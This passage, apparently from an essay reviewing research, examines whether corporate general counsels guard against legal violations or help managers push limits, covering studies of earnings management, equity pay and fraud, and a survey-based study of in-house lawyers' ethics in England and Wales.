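Yu and colleagues studied a narrower kind of accounting decision, changes to the estimates that go into a company's profit, such as how long a machine will last or how many customers won't pay. When a company changes one of these estimates, its profit changes too, and American accounting rules require it to disclose the effect if it is material.

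Suppose hospitals owe the software company $200 million, and it expects never to collect 4% of that. It has 100 million shares and is heading for a profit of 49 cents a share, while stock analysts expect 50. If the finance chief lowers the expected loss from 4% to 3.5%, profit before tax rises by $1 million, or one cent a share, and the company meets the forecast. He may honestly believe the new figure, and it may be more accurate, but he might not have reconsidered the old one if the company had been heading for 55 cents.

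Finance chiefs sometimes make such changes without a good reason. Yu and colleagues describe an SEC case against Rollins, whose finance chief cut the company's reserves in 2016 and 2017 without justification under the accounting rules. This added one cent to earnings per share, and the company met its forecasts.

Yu and colleagues collected 84,638 quarterly observations of companies from 2006 to 2022. They counted a general counsel as part of top management if she was among the company's five best-paid executives. Overall, companies with and without a general counsel in top management changed their estimates about equally often. But in quarters when profit would otherwise have fallen short of the analysts' forecast by two cents a share or less, companies with one were 0.9 percentage points more likely than usual to make a change that raised profit, while companies without one were no more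 likely than usual to do so. Such changes occur in 1.7% of all quarters, so 0.9 points is a rise of about half.

When companies were going to beat the forecast by more than five cents anyway, both groups cut back equally on changes that raised profit. The groups also didn't differ in changes that lowered profit. Yu and colleagues had expected this, because a company that understates its profit is less likely to be sued, so its managers need a lawyer less.

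The companies may still have been correcting bad guesses. Yu and colleagues tested this by checking how well profit predicted later cash flow. If the new estimate is better than the old one, profit should become a better predictor. It did at companies without a general counsel in top management, where the share of the variation in the next quarter's cash flow that their model explained rose from 18.9% to 20.7%. At companies with one, the share fell from 25.8% to 24.2%. The results for cash flow a year ahead were similar. The test covers every change that raised profit, including those made when profit was not close to the forecast, so it is only indirect evidence about the near misses.

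The effect was much weaker at companies that outsiders watched closely. It was 1.2 points at companies that few analysts followed and 1.4 points at companies whose auditor didn't specialise in their industry, but too small to distinguish from zero at companies with many analysts or a specialist auditor. It was also too small to distinguish from zero at companies with a strong culture of integrity, compared with 1.8 points at those with a weak one. Yu and colleagues measured integrity by how often managers used words related to honesty and ethics when they discussed results with investors, which may reflect how managers talk more than how they behave.

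The main result, a difference between the two groups, only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and it narrowly fails when Yu and colleagues reweight the companies to make the groups more alike. The difference becomes clearer when they allow for each company's own usual behaviour, or use a different database to identify powerful general counsels. A bigger problem is that nobody recorded whether the general counsel had anything to do with these changes. Yu and colleagues think she helps managers choose a change they can defend and then document it, but she may have had no part in it and only heard about it afterwards.

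### What other studies found

Other researchers have asked whether investors, lenders and forecasters see companies with a powerful general counsel as safer or riskier. *Are Corporate General Counsels in Top Management Effective Monitors?*, by Al Mamun, Balachandran and colleagues (2018), studied sudden crashes in share prices, which often happen when a company has been holding back bad news. Maryland Smith's *With a Legal Expert in Leadership, Firms Are Less Likely to Overstate Earnings* (2022) summarises research by Black, Ham, Kimbrough and Yee on how readily companies admit to losses. *Corporate General Counsels and Investment Efficiency*, by Atawnah, Michael and colleagues, looked at whether companies invest too much or too little. Yu and colleagues cite a study of profit forecasts by Kwak, Ro and Suk (2012).

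Ham and Koharki report less favorable results in *The Association Between Corporate General Counsel and Firm Credit Risk*, as do Chen, Ke and Wang (2024), who studied the return shareholders demand. In *The Inclusion of General Counsel in Top Management and Tax Avoidance*, Goh, Lee and Ng (2014) studied how hard companies try to reduce their taxes.

| Study | Companies with a general counsel in top management | Role this suggests |
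|---|---|---|
| Kwak and colleagues | Issue more accurate and less optimistic forecasts | Guardian |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | Have a lower risk of a share price crash | Guardian |
| Black and colleagues | Recognise bad news more readily in their accounts | Guardian |
| Atawnah and colleagues | Invest closer to the level a model predicts | Guardian |
| Ham and Koharki | Become riskier borrowers in the eyes of lenders | Partner |
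| Chen and colleagues | Have to offer shareholders a higher return | Partner |
| Goh and colleagues | Pay lower tax rates and use more tax havens | Partner |

None of these studies counts broken rules, and some measure things only distantly related to them. Ham and Koharki found that the average cost of insuring a company's debt against default rose by 27% in the year it appointed a general counsel to top management. They attribute this to lenders' worry that the lawyer will neglect the guardian role. But if companies appoint lawyers when they expect trouble, as Morse and colleagues believe, lenders may have been reacting to the trouble rather than the appointment. The fall in violations after a hiring would then be more impressive.

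Ham's own earlier work shows that the answer depends heavily on the choice of measure. *An Integrated Analysis of the Corporate General Counsel's Impact on Accounting Choices* (Ham, 2015) found that companies with an influential general counsel had steadier share prices and spent less on risky investments, and that share prices did well in years when companies made such appointments. It is hard to see why the same appointment should reassure shareholders and alarm lenders, since lenders normally want steadier companies that take fewer risks. Studies of audit fees disagree even more directly. Yu and colleagues cite one that found auditors charged companies with a prominent general counsel less, and another that found they charged them more.

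### The five best-paid executives

Much of this research relies on a single fact, whether the general counsel is among the company's five best-paid executives. Ham treats this as a sign that she is influential, Morse and colleagues as a sign that she is important, and Hopkins and colleagues as a sign that her pay may have compromised her independence. These studies draw on largely the same companies, so a lawyer whom one researcher considers influential is often one whose independence another questions.

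The two interpretations correspond closely to access and dependence. A general counsel with high pay probably attends the important meetings, but she also has more to lose if she annoys the chief executive. Access may have helped more than dependence hurt when such companies have fewer violations, and less when their accounting is more aggressive. The measure shows only the combined effect, not the size of each.

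Pay rank also puts some general counsels in the wrong group. One who ranks sixth in pay may attend every meeting the chief executive holds, but Yu and colleagues' main measure treats her company the same as one with no general counsel. This affects many companies, because far more have a general counsel as a corporate officer than have one among their top earners. Pay rank also depends on how much the company pays everyone else. But Yu and colleagues got similar results from a database that covers more senior managers, and Morse and colleagues found similar falls in violations when companies hired any general counsel from outside, however well they paid her.

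Goh and colleagues came closer to separating access from dependence by looking only at companies that already had a general counsel in top management. They found more tax avoidance where the chief executive was more powerful relative to the general counsel. The dependence argument predicts this if a guardian should resist tax avoidance, though many shareholders and lawyers would disagree that she should. They also found more tax avoidance where the general counsel had expertise in tax or a related field, which sounds more like a lawyer doing her job well than a loss of independence.

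Pay may also distort the results for reasons that have little to do with rank, because Morse and colleagues found that general counsels with more pay tied to the share price did less monitoring.

### Clear violations and grey areas

In *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?* (2021), Kim reviewed the research on lawyers as gatekeepers and called it complex and mixed. She thought most of it supported the view that general counsels will police serious illegality but tolerate a good deal of aggressive and perhaps unethical conduct. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that the lawyer blocks plans that come too close to the legal limit and helps managers with the rest.

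The best evidence for this pattern is that Morse and colleagues found a fall in violations, while Hopkins and colleagues found aggressive but lawful accounting. Yu and colleagues' near misses also fit the pattern, as does tax avoidance, most of which is legal. Yu and colleagues also cite research on a case where the rules are clear, showing that executives profit less from trading in their own company's shares when the general counsel has to approve the trade.

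However, researchers can count only the violations that somebody discovered. Ham found that, among companies with aggressive accounting, those with an influential general counsel were less likely to face an SEC enforcement action. Among companies that had to correct their published accounts, those with an influential general counsel were also less likely to be sued. When shareholders did sue them, courts dismissed the cases more often, and the settlements were smaller.

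A good lawyer may therefore reduce recorded violations without reducing actual violations. She might know what attracts the SEC's attention and advise managers to avoid it, or she might just be good at defending the company in court. This problem particularly affects Morse and colleagues' lawsuit measures, which leave out dismissed class actions and other suits that ended without a payment. *Does the presence of a general counsel in top management affect securities class action lawsuits?* treats the smaller number of lawsuits as a sign of good governance. It may well be, but good lawyers defending badly run companies could produce the same result.

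Ham also found that companies with an influential general counsel preferred to manage their profits through business decisions, such as when to spend money, and relied less on accounting judgements, so his results don't mean that the general counsel only helps to hide things. A regulator can compare an accounting judgement with the rules, but it has much less basis for objecting when a company puts off an advertising campaign until January. Companies that manage their profits this way break fewer rules, though they may mislead their investors just as much.

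The other half of the pattern, that powerful general counsels have no effect in grey areas, has exceptions as well. Kwak and colleagues found that companies with powerful general counsels make more cautious and accurate forecasts, and Black and colleagues found that such companies recognise losses sooner. Forecasting and recognising losses both involve plenty of judgement, so some lawful but questionable conduct evidently does decline.

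Most of these results make more sense if the general counsel is mainly guarding the company against legal risk. Investors who lose money because a company exaggerated its profits or withheld bad news can sue it, so she pushes for caution. An investor suing over the expected rate of unpaid hospital bills would have to prove that 3.5% was an unreasonable estimate, and few would try. She therefore has little legal reason to object to that estimate, and if the company narrowly misses its forecast, the chief executive will be unhappy with everyone who objected.

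Black and colleagues tested this using two court rulings. The first, in 1999, made it harder to sue companies in the Ninth Circuit, a federal court region covering most of the western United States, and the second, in 2007, effectively reversed it. Companies didn't choose these rulings, so the results don't depend on which companies decide to promote a lawyer. According to Maryland Smith, companies in the region with a general counsel in senior management became far less cautious in their accounts while the risk of lawsuits was lower. Companies there without such a lawyer didn't respond to the rulings, and neither did companies elsewhere that had one. Companies with a powerful general counsel also became more cautious in their accounts when shareholders had recently sued other companies in the same industry.

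The general counsels in this study seem to have followed the law closely, including when it became more lenient in 1999. A lawyer who valued honest accounts in themselves would have had no reason to relax then. Following the law closely is valuable where the law is strict. It is also compatible with both access and dependence, since a lawyer needs to know about a plan to assess its legal risk and may find it hard to object on any other ground.

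In the hospital case, such a general counsel would probably stop the commission if she learned that the distributor belonged to the official's brother, because bribery could lead to prosecution. She would be less likely to stop the clause on patients' records, which is legal in the hospitals' country, because the patients probably couldn't sue.

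## Does pay tied to the share price divert lawyers from guarding?

The general counsel in the hospital case may own shares in the software company. If she does, and the $40 million contract pushes up the share price, she gains along with the sales chief, and raising a doubt about page 71 could cost her money. Many companies pay their general counsel partly through an equity incentive, meaning shares or options whose value rises and falls with the share price. The lawyers in top management whom Morse and colleagues studied gained an average of $55,000 when the share price rose by 1%, as much as if they each owned $5.5 million of shares. About a third had no recorded equity incentive.

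Kim wanted companies to limit pay tied to the share price, and Hopkins and colleagues suspected that high pay in general compromises a lawyer's judgement. Morse and colleagues theorized instead that a lawyer with shares stays honest but spends her time differently.

### A lawyer's limited time

In their theory, work on the business always adds to the company's value. For example, a lawyer might assess who would be liable if a self-driving car crashed, before the company spends money developing one. Guarding adds value only if it prevents a breach. A breach does great damage to the company and may end her career, but if she is already fairly diligent, another hour of checking barely reduces the risk, though the risk rises faster and faster as she cuts back. Shares reward her for business work, so she will usually do more of it if she owns more shares.

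An invented example shows how this works. A lawyer spends a share x of her time on business work, which adds 40x million dollars to the company's value. The chance of a breach is 0.2x², so it is zero if she only guards, 5% if she splits her time evenly and 20% if she never guards. A breach costs the company $100 million and costs her personally L million, in penalties, lost salary and damage to her reputation. She owns a share s of the company. In millions of dollars, she maximises

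40sx − 0.2x²(L + 100s)

The first part is her share of what the business work adds, and the second is what she can expect to lose from a breach. She stops adding business work when the next hour would cost her as much as it earns her, that is, when 40s = 0.4x(L + 100s). This gives

x = 100s / (L + 100s)

| Her personal loss from a breach (L) | Her share of the company (s) | Time on business work (x) | Chance of a breach | Company's expected gain |
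|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.5% | 20% | 0.8% | $7.2 million |
| $2 million | 2% | 50% | 5% | $15 million |
| $10 million | 0.5% | 5% | 0.05% | $1.9 million |
| $10 million | 2% | 17% | 0.6% | $6.1 million |

When the lawyer faces a personal loss of $10 million, her situation resembles a sign-off duty. Quadrupling her shares makes a breach about 12 times as likely, but the chance stays below 1%. When she faces a loss of $2 million, her situation is more like monitoring, where it is harder to blame her for a problem she never looked into. Quadrupling her shares then raises the chance of a breach by more than four percentage points. If the theory is right, equity incentives should noticeably weaken monitoring but do little harm to sign-off duties.

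The personal losses can be large. Morse and colleagues cite research on people whom American authorities held responsible for false financial reporting, which found that 93% had lost their jobs by the end of the case. *Executive Gatekeepers* (Morse, Wang and Wu, 2015), an early draft of their study, mentions the former general counsel of Comverse Technology, who paid over $3 million in penalties and was permanently banned from serving as an officer or director of any listed company.

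The company's expected gain rises with the lawyer's stake, which may be why it gives her one. With these invented numbers, shareholders would do best if she never guarded at all, accepting a 20% chance of a breach in return for an expected gain of $20 million. Morse and colleagues worried that the title of general counsel could become "window dressing" for a public that expects full guarding. They didn't claim that less guarding was bad for the company. A calculation of the company's gain leaves out others whom a breach might hurt, such as patients whose records leak.

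They also allowed for a less deliberate explanation. A company may want its lawyer to guard but have to offer her shares because its competitors do. The incentive then distorts her work in a way the company didn't choose.

### Lawyers from companies and from law firms

The theory is hard to test because companies decide how to pay their lawyers. A fast-growing company might pay everyone in shares and also attract a lot of lawsuits, whatever its general counsel does.

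Morse and colleagues therefore compared newly hired general counsels who came from other companies with those who came from law firms. They expected an equity incentive to divert the law-firm lawyers less, at least at first. A missed fraud could ruin these lawyers' reputations, which they had built entirely on legal work. They were also trained to avoid risk, and they needed time to learn the company's business before they could contribute much to it. Morse and colleagues also cited a 1995 study by the sociologist Jean Wallace, who found that lawyers in companies were significantly less committed to the legal profession than those in law firms.

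Suppose that among lawyers from other companies, those with large equity incentives see 3 more frauds per 100 companies than those with small ones. Among lawyers from law firms, the difference is only 1. If the law-firm lawyers don't respond to the incentive, that 1 must come from something else about companies that pay in shares. The remaining 2 are then the effect of the incentive on lawyers from other companies. (These numbers are also invented.)

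The test covered 414 hires. Morse and colleagues matched the companies and compared the years before and after each hire, as in their test of hiring any lawyer. In one version they also controlled for the chief executive's equity incentives, in case companies that pay their leaders heavily in shares differ from others.

### How much guarding is lost

Among lawyers hired from other companies, an equity incentive worth an extra $22,000 for each 1% rise in the share price (one standard deviation) went with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of securities fraud each year. Two years after the hire, the $22,000 difference had grown to about $60,000.

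Hiring a lawyer into top management normally lowered a company's chance of committing securities fraud in a given year from about 54 in 1,000 to about 37 in 1,000. If the lawyer had a large equity incentive, the chance fell only to about 50 in 1,000.

In the study by Morse and colleagues, the reduction in fraud from having an executive lawyer shrinks from 31.4% to 6.6% when the lawyer has large equity incentives, so more than three quarters of the benefit disappears. The published summary is easy to misread as saying that only a quarter is lost, because they write that these lawyers prevent "25 percent fewer breaches than are typically mitigated" by having an executive lawyer. The 25% is a share of the original fraud rate.

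In the 2015 draft, Morse and colleagues measured the loss as a share of the benefit itself and found it was 67% to 90%. The study's headline number therefore seems to fall sharply between the draft and the final version, although the results hardly changed. Smith School of Business' *Are Internal Watchdogs More Like Bloodhounds or Poodles?* summarises another early version, in which equity incentives cancelled only 18% of the benefit. That figure covers uncaught misreporting, which Morse and colleagues estimated from warning signs in companies' accounts. The 2015 draft reports a similar loss on this measure, 12% to 19%. So the lawyer may lose most of her value as a guardian or less than a fifth of it, depending on which wrongdoing is counted.

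The main estimate of 1.3 points is also imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The standard error is consistent with anything from a slight fall in fraud to a rise of about 2.8 points, which would more than cancel the benefit. When Morse and colleagues left out frauds that overlapped with an SEC accounting case, the estimate rose to 1.5 points and was significant at the 5% level. For other lawsuits, the effect was about as large but not statistically significant. All three effects were significant in a less strict version of the test, which treated each year as a separate observation.

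Equity incentives had no detectable effect on sign-off duties, as the theory predicts. The evidence is fairly strong for insider trading, where the estimate is precise enough to rule out an increase comparable to the one in securities fraud. It is weaker for accounting violations, where the data can't rule out an effect that large. Even a sharp rise in a very small risk, as in the invented example, would be hard to detect with 414 hires.

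### Too busy or less willing?

If equity incentives made lawyers spend less time guarding, the lawyers should also have spent more time on the business. Morse and colleagues found only weak signs of this. At companies that hired lawyers from other companies, a larger equity incentive went with about 5% more spending on buildings and equipment, relative to what the company already had, and a somewhat higher chance of filing a patent. Research spending rose by almost 8%, but only when Morse and colleagues left out lawyers without a recorded equity incentive. The number of business lines didn't clearly change.

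The results were less precise in the strictest version of the test, and Morse and colleagues asked readers to treat them with caution. The measures reflect the lawyer's own work only indirectly, since many people help decide whether to build a factory. She could spend far more time on the business without much change in any of these measures.

On the dependence argument, a general counsel with shares might instead have time to look into the distributor but prefer not to, because the answer could cost her money. The data don't distinguish this explanation from the one that she was too busy, since both predict more frauds and the data don't record how she spent her time. Both also predict that sign-off duties hold up, since the fear of losing her job would deter a reluctant lawyer as well as a busy one. The difference matters to a company that wants more guarding, because hiring a deputy would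 help a general counsel who was too busy to check who owned the distributor, but not one who preferred not to know.

Morse and colleagues also analyzed shares and options separately in the 2015 draft. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so its holder gains when the share price rises but can't lose more than the option is worth. They found that options were associated with more fraud and shares were not.

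The invented example shows why options might be worse. Suppose the lawyer still gets her share of what the business work adds, but in a breach she loses only her own $2 million and bears none of the company's loss. A 0.5% stake would then lead her to spend 25% of her time on business work. With a 2% stake she would spend all her time on it, and the chance of a breach would be 20% instead of 5%. Real options are less extreme, because a breach can also make them worthless. The result for options doesn't settle whether lawyers are too busy to guard or less willing to, because options would also give a reluctant lawyer less to fear from a breach.

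### Missing shares and other doubts

The database that Morse and colleagues used often didn't report how many shares executives below the chief executive owned. They treated these missing holdings as zero, so a lawyer with $5 million of shares could appear to have none. When they repeated the main test without lawyers with no recorded equity incentive, they lost about 45% of the observations but got similar results. This only partly solves the problem, because a lawyer whose options were recorded but whose shares were missing stayed in the test with an understated incentive.

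The gaps probably don't invalidate the main result. Morse and colleagues measured the incentive in the year of the hire, when a newcomer's stake consists mostly of what the company has just given her. Random gaps also tend to hide an effect rather than create one. The gaps are a bigger problem for the comparison between options and shares, because shares may have seemed harmless only because so many of them were missing from the data.

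The assumption about law-firm lawyers matters more. Morse and colleagues argued in the draft that their test would be conservative if this assumption was wrong. That is true if equity incentives divert law-firm lawyers too, because the test measures only the difference between the groups. But an equity incentive might instead make a law-firm lawyer guard harder, since she would now lose money as well as her reputation if there were a fraud. The test would then exaggerate how much the incentive diverts lawyers who came from other companies.

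The detailed results give some reason to worry about this. In the strictest version of the analysis, about a third of the difference arose because companies whose lawyers came from law firms had fewer frauds when the lawyer had a larger equity incentive. This could easily be chance, or it could reflect something else about companies that pay in shares, in which case Morse and colleagues were right to subtract it. If the incentive itself reduced fraud at these companies, the estimated rise in fraud for lawyers from other companies falls from 1.3 points to about 0.9.

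Companies may also hire the two kinds of lawyer for different jobs. A company that wants a strategist might recruit from another company and pay her in shares, without expecting much guarding. The shares would then reflect the job she was hired to do and wouldn't have changed her behaviour. The 2015 draft calls such lawyers "totems" of the guardian role. Morse and colleagues found that companies hiring from other companies did not have more patents, acquisitions or lines of business than those hiring from law firms. The law-firm lawyers also received larger equity incentives, the opposite of what one would expect under this explanation. Morse and colleagues thought the explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out. In either case, investors who trusted the title of general counsel would get less guarding than they expected.

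### Executives with shares

More recent research on equity pay and rule-breaking covers executives in general, not lawyers. In *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance*, Bouwmeester and Matthaei compared executive pay with government fines at 684 listed American companies between 2000 and 2025. They included only companies with at least one fine. Most of the fines were for employment, environmental and safety violations, and many went to subsidiaries.

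Bouwmeester and Matthaei found that companies received more fines when equity made up a larger share of executive pay. They report that an increase of a fifth in this share, for example from 40% to 48%, is associated with 16.5% more fines, but the coefficient in their results seems to imply only about 3%. The relationship disappears when they control for changes that affect every company in a given year, such as stricter enforcement. They suggest that this control may remove part of a real effect, because equity pay became more common over the period.

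A second measure was the amount an executive gains when the share price rises by 1%, the same kind of measure that Morse and colleagues used for lawyers. Companies whose executives had more to gain received more fines, even after the adjustment for the year. But Bouwmeester and Matthaei found no significant relationship between this measure and the average size of the fines.

Bouwmeester and Matthaei also found fewer fines at companies that paid high salaries relative to their size, and concluded that safe pay makes executives more compliant. This is less convincing, because salaries alone had no significant effect. Salary relative to size falls whenever a company grows, and larger companies receive more fines. They adjusted for company size, but some of its influence may remain.

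Other studies mostly agree. Tarsalewska (2025) describes research in The Accounting Review that found more workplace misconduct at companies that rewarded their chief executives heavily with options. Bouwmeester and Matthaei cite similar findings for managers of American restaurant companies and executives of listed Chinese companies. They also cite Gencer (2021), who found fewer violations at companies that excluded certain cost savings from the results used to set executives' pay. An executive at such a company may have less to gain from skipping a safety inspection.

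These executives can raise their own pay by cutting corners or by pressing their staff to do so. A general counsel's role is usually to notice and object, so the studies can't show that shares make her a worse guardian, but they do suggest that she may have more to guard against. If a company pays all its leaders in shares, managers may propose more doubtful plans, and the general counsel has more reason to let them through. But her own stake is usually much smaller. In the companies that Morse and colleagues studied, a general counsel gained about 6% as much as the chief executive when the share price rose.

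Their data end in 2012, and performance pay is now a large part of what general counsels earn. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, performance incentives made up 35% of pay in 2024 for 161 general counsels at the 500 largest American companies, or about $1 million, compared with about $671,000 in salary. Bloomberg Government's *Geopolitical, Tech Risks Fuel Rising Legal Chief Compensation* (2026) reports on a survey of legal chiefs' pay in 2024 and 2025. The biggest change was in how companies split pay between a fixed amount and performance incentives.

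The effect on guarding may depend on the kind of performance a company rewards. If the software company paid its general counsel a bonus for quarterly revenue, she would earn it by getting the hospital contract signed on Friday. If the bribe came to light two years later, her shares would lose value, but she would keep the bonus unless the company had a right to reclaim it. The bonus would therefore work more like an option than a share.

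## How does wanting to be helpful change legal advice?

A general counsel with no shares and no bonus still has a reason to please the sales chief, because sales staff who find her difficult can bring her their contracts later or not at all. So wanting to be helpful could affect her advice about page 71 even if her pay didn't.

Richard Moorhead, Steven Vaughan and Cristina Godinho studied this in England and Wales for their 2018 book *In-House Lawyers' Ethics*, which Moorhead and Vaughan summarised in The Practice's *The Tournament of Influence* (2019). They interviewed 67 in-house lawyers and senior compliance staff and drew on a survey of 400 in-house lawyers, more than two thirds of whom were general counsels or held other senior posts. According to Legal Futures' *Major study*, a quarter of the 400 worked in the public sector, 7% for charities and the rest in business.

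### Five attitudes to the job

The survey asked lawyers how far they agreed with various statements about their role. Moorhead and colleagues grouped the statements that people tended to answer in the same way, which gave them five attitudes:

| Attitude | What a lawyer with this attitude believes |
|---|---|
| Commercial | She should add value to the business, and its success matters to her |
| Ethical | She should advise on what is right as well as what is legal |
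| Independent | Her judgement should be her own, and others should see that it is |
| Exploiting uncertainty | She should find loopholes and help the business benefit from unclear law |
| Neutral adviser | She advises, and the organisation decides |

The lawyers agreed most strongly with the commercial attitude, then with the ethical and independent attitudes, and somewhat less with the neutral adviser attitude. Only exploiting uncertainty really divided them, and on the whole they leaned against it. Most therefore saw themselves as both partners and guardians, which fits Nelson and Nielsen's finding that the same lawyer can be a cop or an entrepreneur as circumstances change.

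When asked about conflicts between these aims, 65% of the lawyers said that achieving what the organisation wants has to be the main priority. Some 12% thought commercial desirability was more important than their professional judgement when the two conflicted, and 9% would avoid saying no to the organisation even when they had no lawful alternative to suggest. Another question found that 30% thought the emphasis on commercial awareness sometimes inhibits lawyers in doing their job.

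The 65% looks worse than it is, because the organisation is the client. But the professional rules in England and Wales put the administration of justice above the client's interests when the two conflict, and many of the interviewees understood the rules only vaguely. The 9%, about 36 lawyers, is harder to excuse. The true share could be higher, since this is awkward to admit. But some of them may only have meant that they would look very hard for another way first.

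Almost half of the lawyers said that their organisation sometimes acted against their advice on legally important matters. This isn't always misconduct, because a company may lawfully accept a risk that its lawyer would rather avoid. Most lawyers also had reason to expect criticism for objecting, since 80% said that their department sometimes faced it for slowing or inhibiting decisions.

The pressure can't come only from profit. Lawyers in the public sector, where there is no share price to raise, reported more ethical pressure and worse relations with their employers than lawyers in business did.

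### The tournament of influence

Each piece of work an in-house lawyer does affects whether her colleagues will consult her again and whether they will listen when she objects. Moorhead et al. call this continual competition to be heard the "tournament of influence". In-house lawyers start at a disadvantage because many managers expect them to block deals, so they go out of their way to be useful.

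One senior lawyer, whom Amy Salyzyn quotes in her Jotwell review of the book, said she wins people over by making money for the company, negotiating well and sorting out messes nobody else wants. When she has to do something unpopular in front of the board, she uses up "all the brownie points" she has earned. Her colleagues may later admit she was right, or just decide she is a bit difficult but useful to have around.

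Duncan (2019), in a review of the book *In-House Lawyers' Ethics*, argued that a lawyer who usually explains the risks and lets managers go ahead, as long as nothing criminal is involved, has more influence when she must refuse than one who always says no. Duncan expected ethical purists to find this approach extremely uncomfortable, but thought it might be the most effective way to prevent serious wrongdoing.

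Managers also learn more from a refusal when refusals are rare. If the general counsel objects to every second contract, the sales chief can't tell whether her latest objection is about a bribe or a badly drafted sentence. He has good reason to listen if she has refused only twice in five years.

But saving refusals for large matters works only if a lawyer can recognize those matters when they come up. On the slippery slope Langevoort describes, they don't look large at the time, so she may never see an obvious moment to refuse.

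She also has to be willing to refuse at some point, even though it will use up some of her colleagues' goodwill. Moorhead and colleagues found that in-house lawyers were terrified of seeming difficult, because colleagues might then stop coming to them for advice when they should. A lawyer with this fear could put off refusing for her whole career. We can't tell from the interviews how common this is, because a lawyer who will never refuse anything can sincerely say she is waiting for something important enough.

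Refusing is probably easier in some organisations than in others. Interviewees from sectors with a history of scandals tended to think their employers recognised and valued their independence. In other sectors, many thought the business saw them as just another employee.

### How to avoid saying no

A lawyer who is reluctant to refuse seldom has to approve something she thinks is unlawful. Moorhead and colleagues describe several ways she can avoid doing either.

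One is to answer a narrow question. If the sales chief asks only whether the liability clause is enforceable, the general counsel can truthfully say that it is and not mention page 71. Some companies build this into the lawyer's job. In *Legal Risk*, by Moorhead and Vaughan, 34 senior in-house lawyers and compliance staff described how their organisations handle legal risk. Some defined it narrowly, as the risk that comes from unclear law or faulty legal work. Moorhead and Vaughan warned that under this definition lawyers may be responsible only for the tasks others give them.

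Lawyers can also describe the facts in a way that makes the legal test easier to pass. For example, they might call a 12% commission to an unknown firm "local sales support", which sounds less suspicious. Or they can raise a concern without pressing it. The general counsel might write at the end of a long email that someone should look into the distributor in due course, and the company would still sign on Friday. If the commission turned out to be a bribe, she could use the email to show that she had raised the concern.

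Lawyers do these things for different reasons. The risk may be tolerable, the lawyer may be saving her influence for something worse, or she may want people to think well of her. All three produce the same email, so the chief executive can't tell which it was, and the lawyer may not be sure herself. One interviewee gave a simpler explanation, which he called "shouty man syndrome". He said that when someone inside the company is shouting for an urgent answer, lawyers too often end up being helpful by giving one that is wrong in the long term.

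Narrow advice can also turn into a broader claim as people repeat it. Moorhead (2015), in *Corporate Lawyers*, gives the example of British banks that sent customers letters in the names of law firms that didn't exist. In Moorhead's reconstruction, a lawyer tells the business that it hasn't broken the Business Names Act and that, as far as she knows, the letters aren't unlawful. The chief executive then announces that the company has acted "entirely within the law".

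Moorhead also drew on interviews with 21 mostly very senior lawyers, 12 of them in-house. Some felt uneasy about using unclear law for a client's benefit, but reassured themselves that the business decided which risks to take and was responsible for the result. The business could say that its lawyers were comfortable. Moorhead called this "mutually assured irresponsibility", since everyone involved can say someone else is responsible.

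### The ride-hailing app

Moorhead and Vaughan invented a case to show how these habits combine. A lawyer works for a ride-hailing company called Hike, whose chief executive wants to stop regulators from testing whether it obeys the law. Hike would change its app so that officials who try to book a ride can't get one. The lawyer finds that this might be perverting the course of justice, a serious crime in English law. There is no similar case, but the plan fits the definition. She puts the chance that a prosecution would succeed at 51%, though she thinks one is unlikely.

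The lawyer could tell the board that the plan is extremely risky and could lead to prosecution and threaten Hike's licence. Or she could say that there are no insurmountable legal barriers and that it is legally reasonable to go ahead. She could base either report on the same research. The chief executive can push her towards the milder one by asking only about clear legal barriers, or by telling her that he doesn't want detail, just a yes or no for the board.

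The milder report sounds reasonable because it blurs the difference between committing a crime and being convicted of one. By her own estimate, the plan is slightly more likely than not to be a crime. If she puts the chance of prosecution at 5% (an invented figure), the chance of a conviction is only about 1 in 40. A board used to taking commercial risks might accept that, even though the low chance of prosecution doesn't make the plan any more lawful.

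Many of the interviewees didn't seem to accept Heineman's ban on such calculations where the law is clear, and they were vague about which lines they wouldn't cross. A lawyer who wants to help can also accept the ban but say that it doesn't apply because the law is unclear, as Hike's lawyer can here.

Moorhead and colleagues expected her choice to depend on how she saw her job and on the company's habits. If she sees herself as a neutral adviser, she may tell the board the odds and let it decide. If she thinks her job is to exploit uncertainty, she may argue the chief executive's case as she would in court. She would then be considering whether he might be right, but the company needs to know whether he is right and how bad it would be if he were wrong.

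### Loopholes and conscience

Moorhead and colleagues couldn't measure misconduct directly, so they used two established psychological scales. *Mapping the moral compass*, the report on the survey, defines moral attentiveness as the extent to which people notice moral problems and treat them as moral problems. Moral disengagement is the extent to which people are inclined to behave unethically without feeling distress.

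Lawyers who thought they should exploit legal uncertainty had a weaker ethical inclination on average. Moorhead and colleagues took this to mean that these lawyers are probably more likely to lie and cheat. Lawyers strongly committed to independence or to ethics had a stronger ethical inclination.

The commercial attitude had mixed effects. More commercial lawyers were perhaps more likely to miss ethical problems, but the results cast only some doubt on the attitude. Legal Futures' *In-house lawyers' ethics*, which covers a later report on the same research, says more firmly that the more commercially minded lawyers were, the less likely they were to see a problem as a moral one.

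These results are more worrying for one way of playing the partner role, exploiting uncertainty in the law, than for the role as a whole. A general counsel can be commercial by cutting the hospital contract from 90 pages to 40, without looking for a gap in the law on patients' records. But it may be hard to encourage the first kind of help and not the second, because a clever answer where the law is unclear is one of the most useful things a lawyer can offer a business. In the survey, 36% agreed that lawyers should identify loopholes that benefit the business.

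The scales measure inclination, and a lawyer with a poor score might still behave well because she is afraid of losing her licence. The survey also can't show what causes what. Years of looking for loopholes may weaken a lawyer's conscience, but people with fewer scruples may also prefer that kind of work, and some companies may both hire such people and encourage them. Part of the connection could come from the questions. Someone with a relaxed attitude to rules might approve of loopholes and score highly on moral disengagement without either having caused the other.

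Pressure affects lawyers differently. The later report describes 12% of the lawyers as "champions", who noticed moral issues and dealt with them despite significant ethical pressure. They were twice as likely to work in public service as in business. A group of similar size, the "comfortably numb", were the worst at noticing moral issues and didn't care when they did notice. Most of the others were "coasters", whose work didn't test them or who didn't test themselves.

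### Taking a side

A survey can't show whether a helpful lawyer knows she is shading her advice. If Hike's lawyer hoped the plan was lawful, she might honestly put the chance of a successful prosecution at 45% instead of 51%. Experiments are better at detecting this kind of honest bias, because researchers can randomly assign people to a side of a dispute and then ask them what they believe.

In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students negotiated in pairs over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student in each pair played a plaintiff suing the other for $100,000, and both read the same 27 pages about the case. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages awarded the plaintiff, and a close guess earned a reward.

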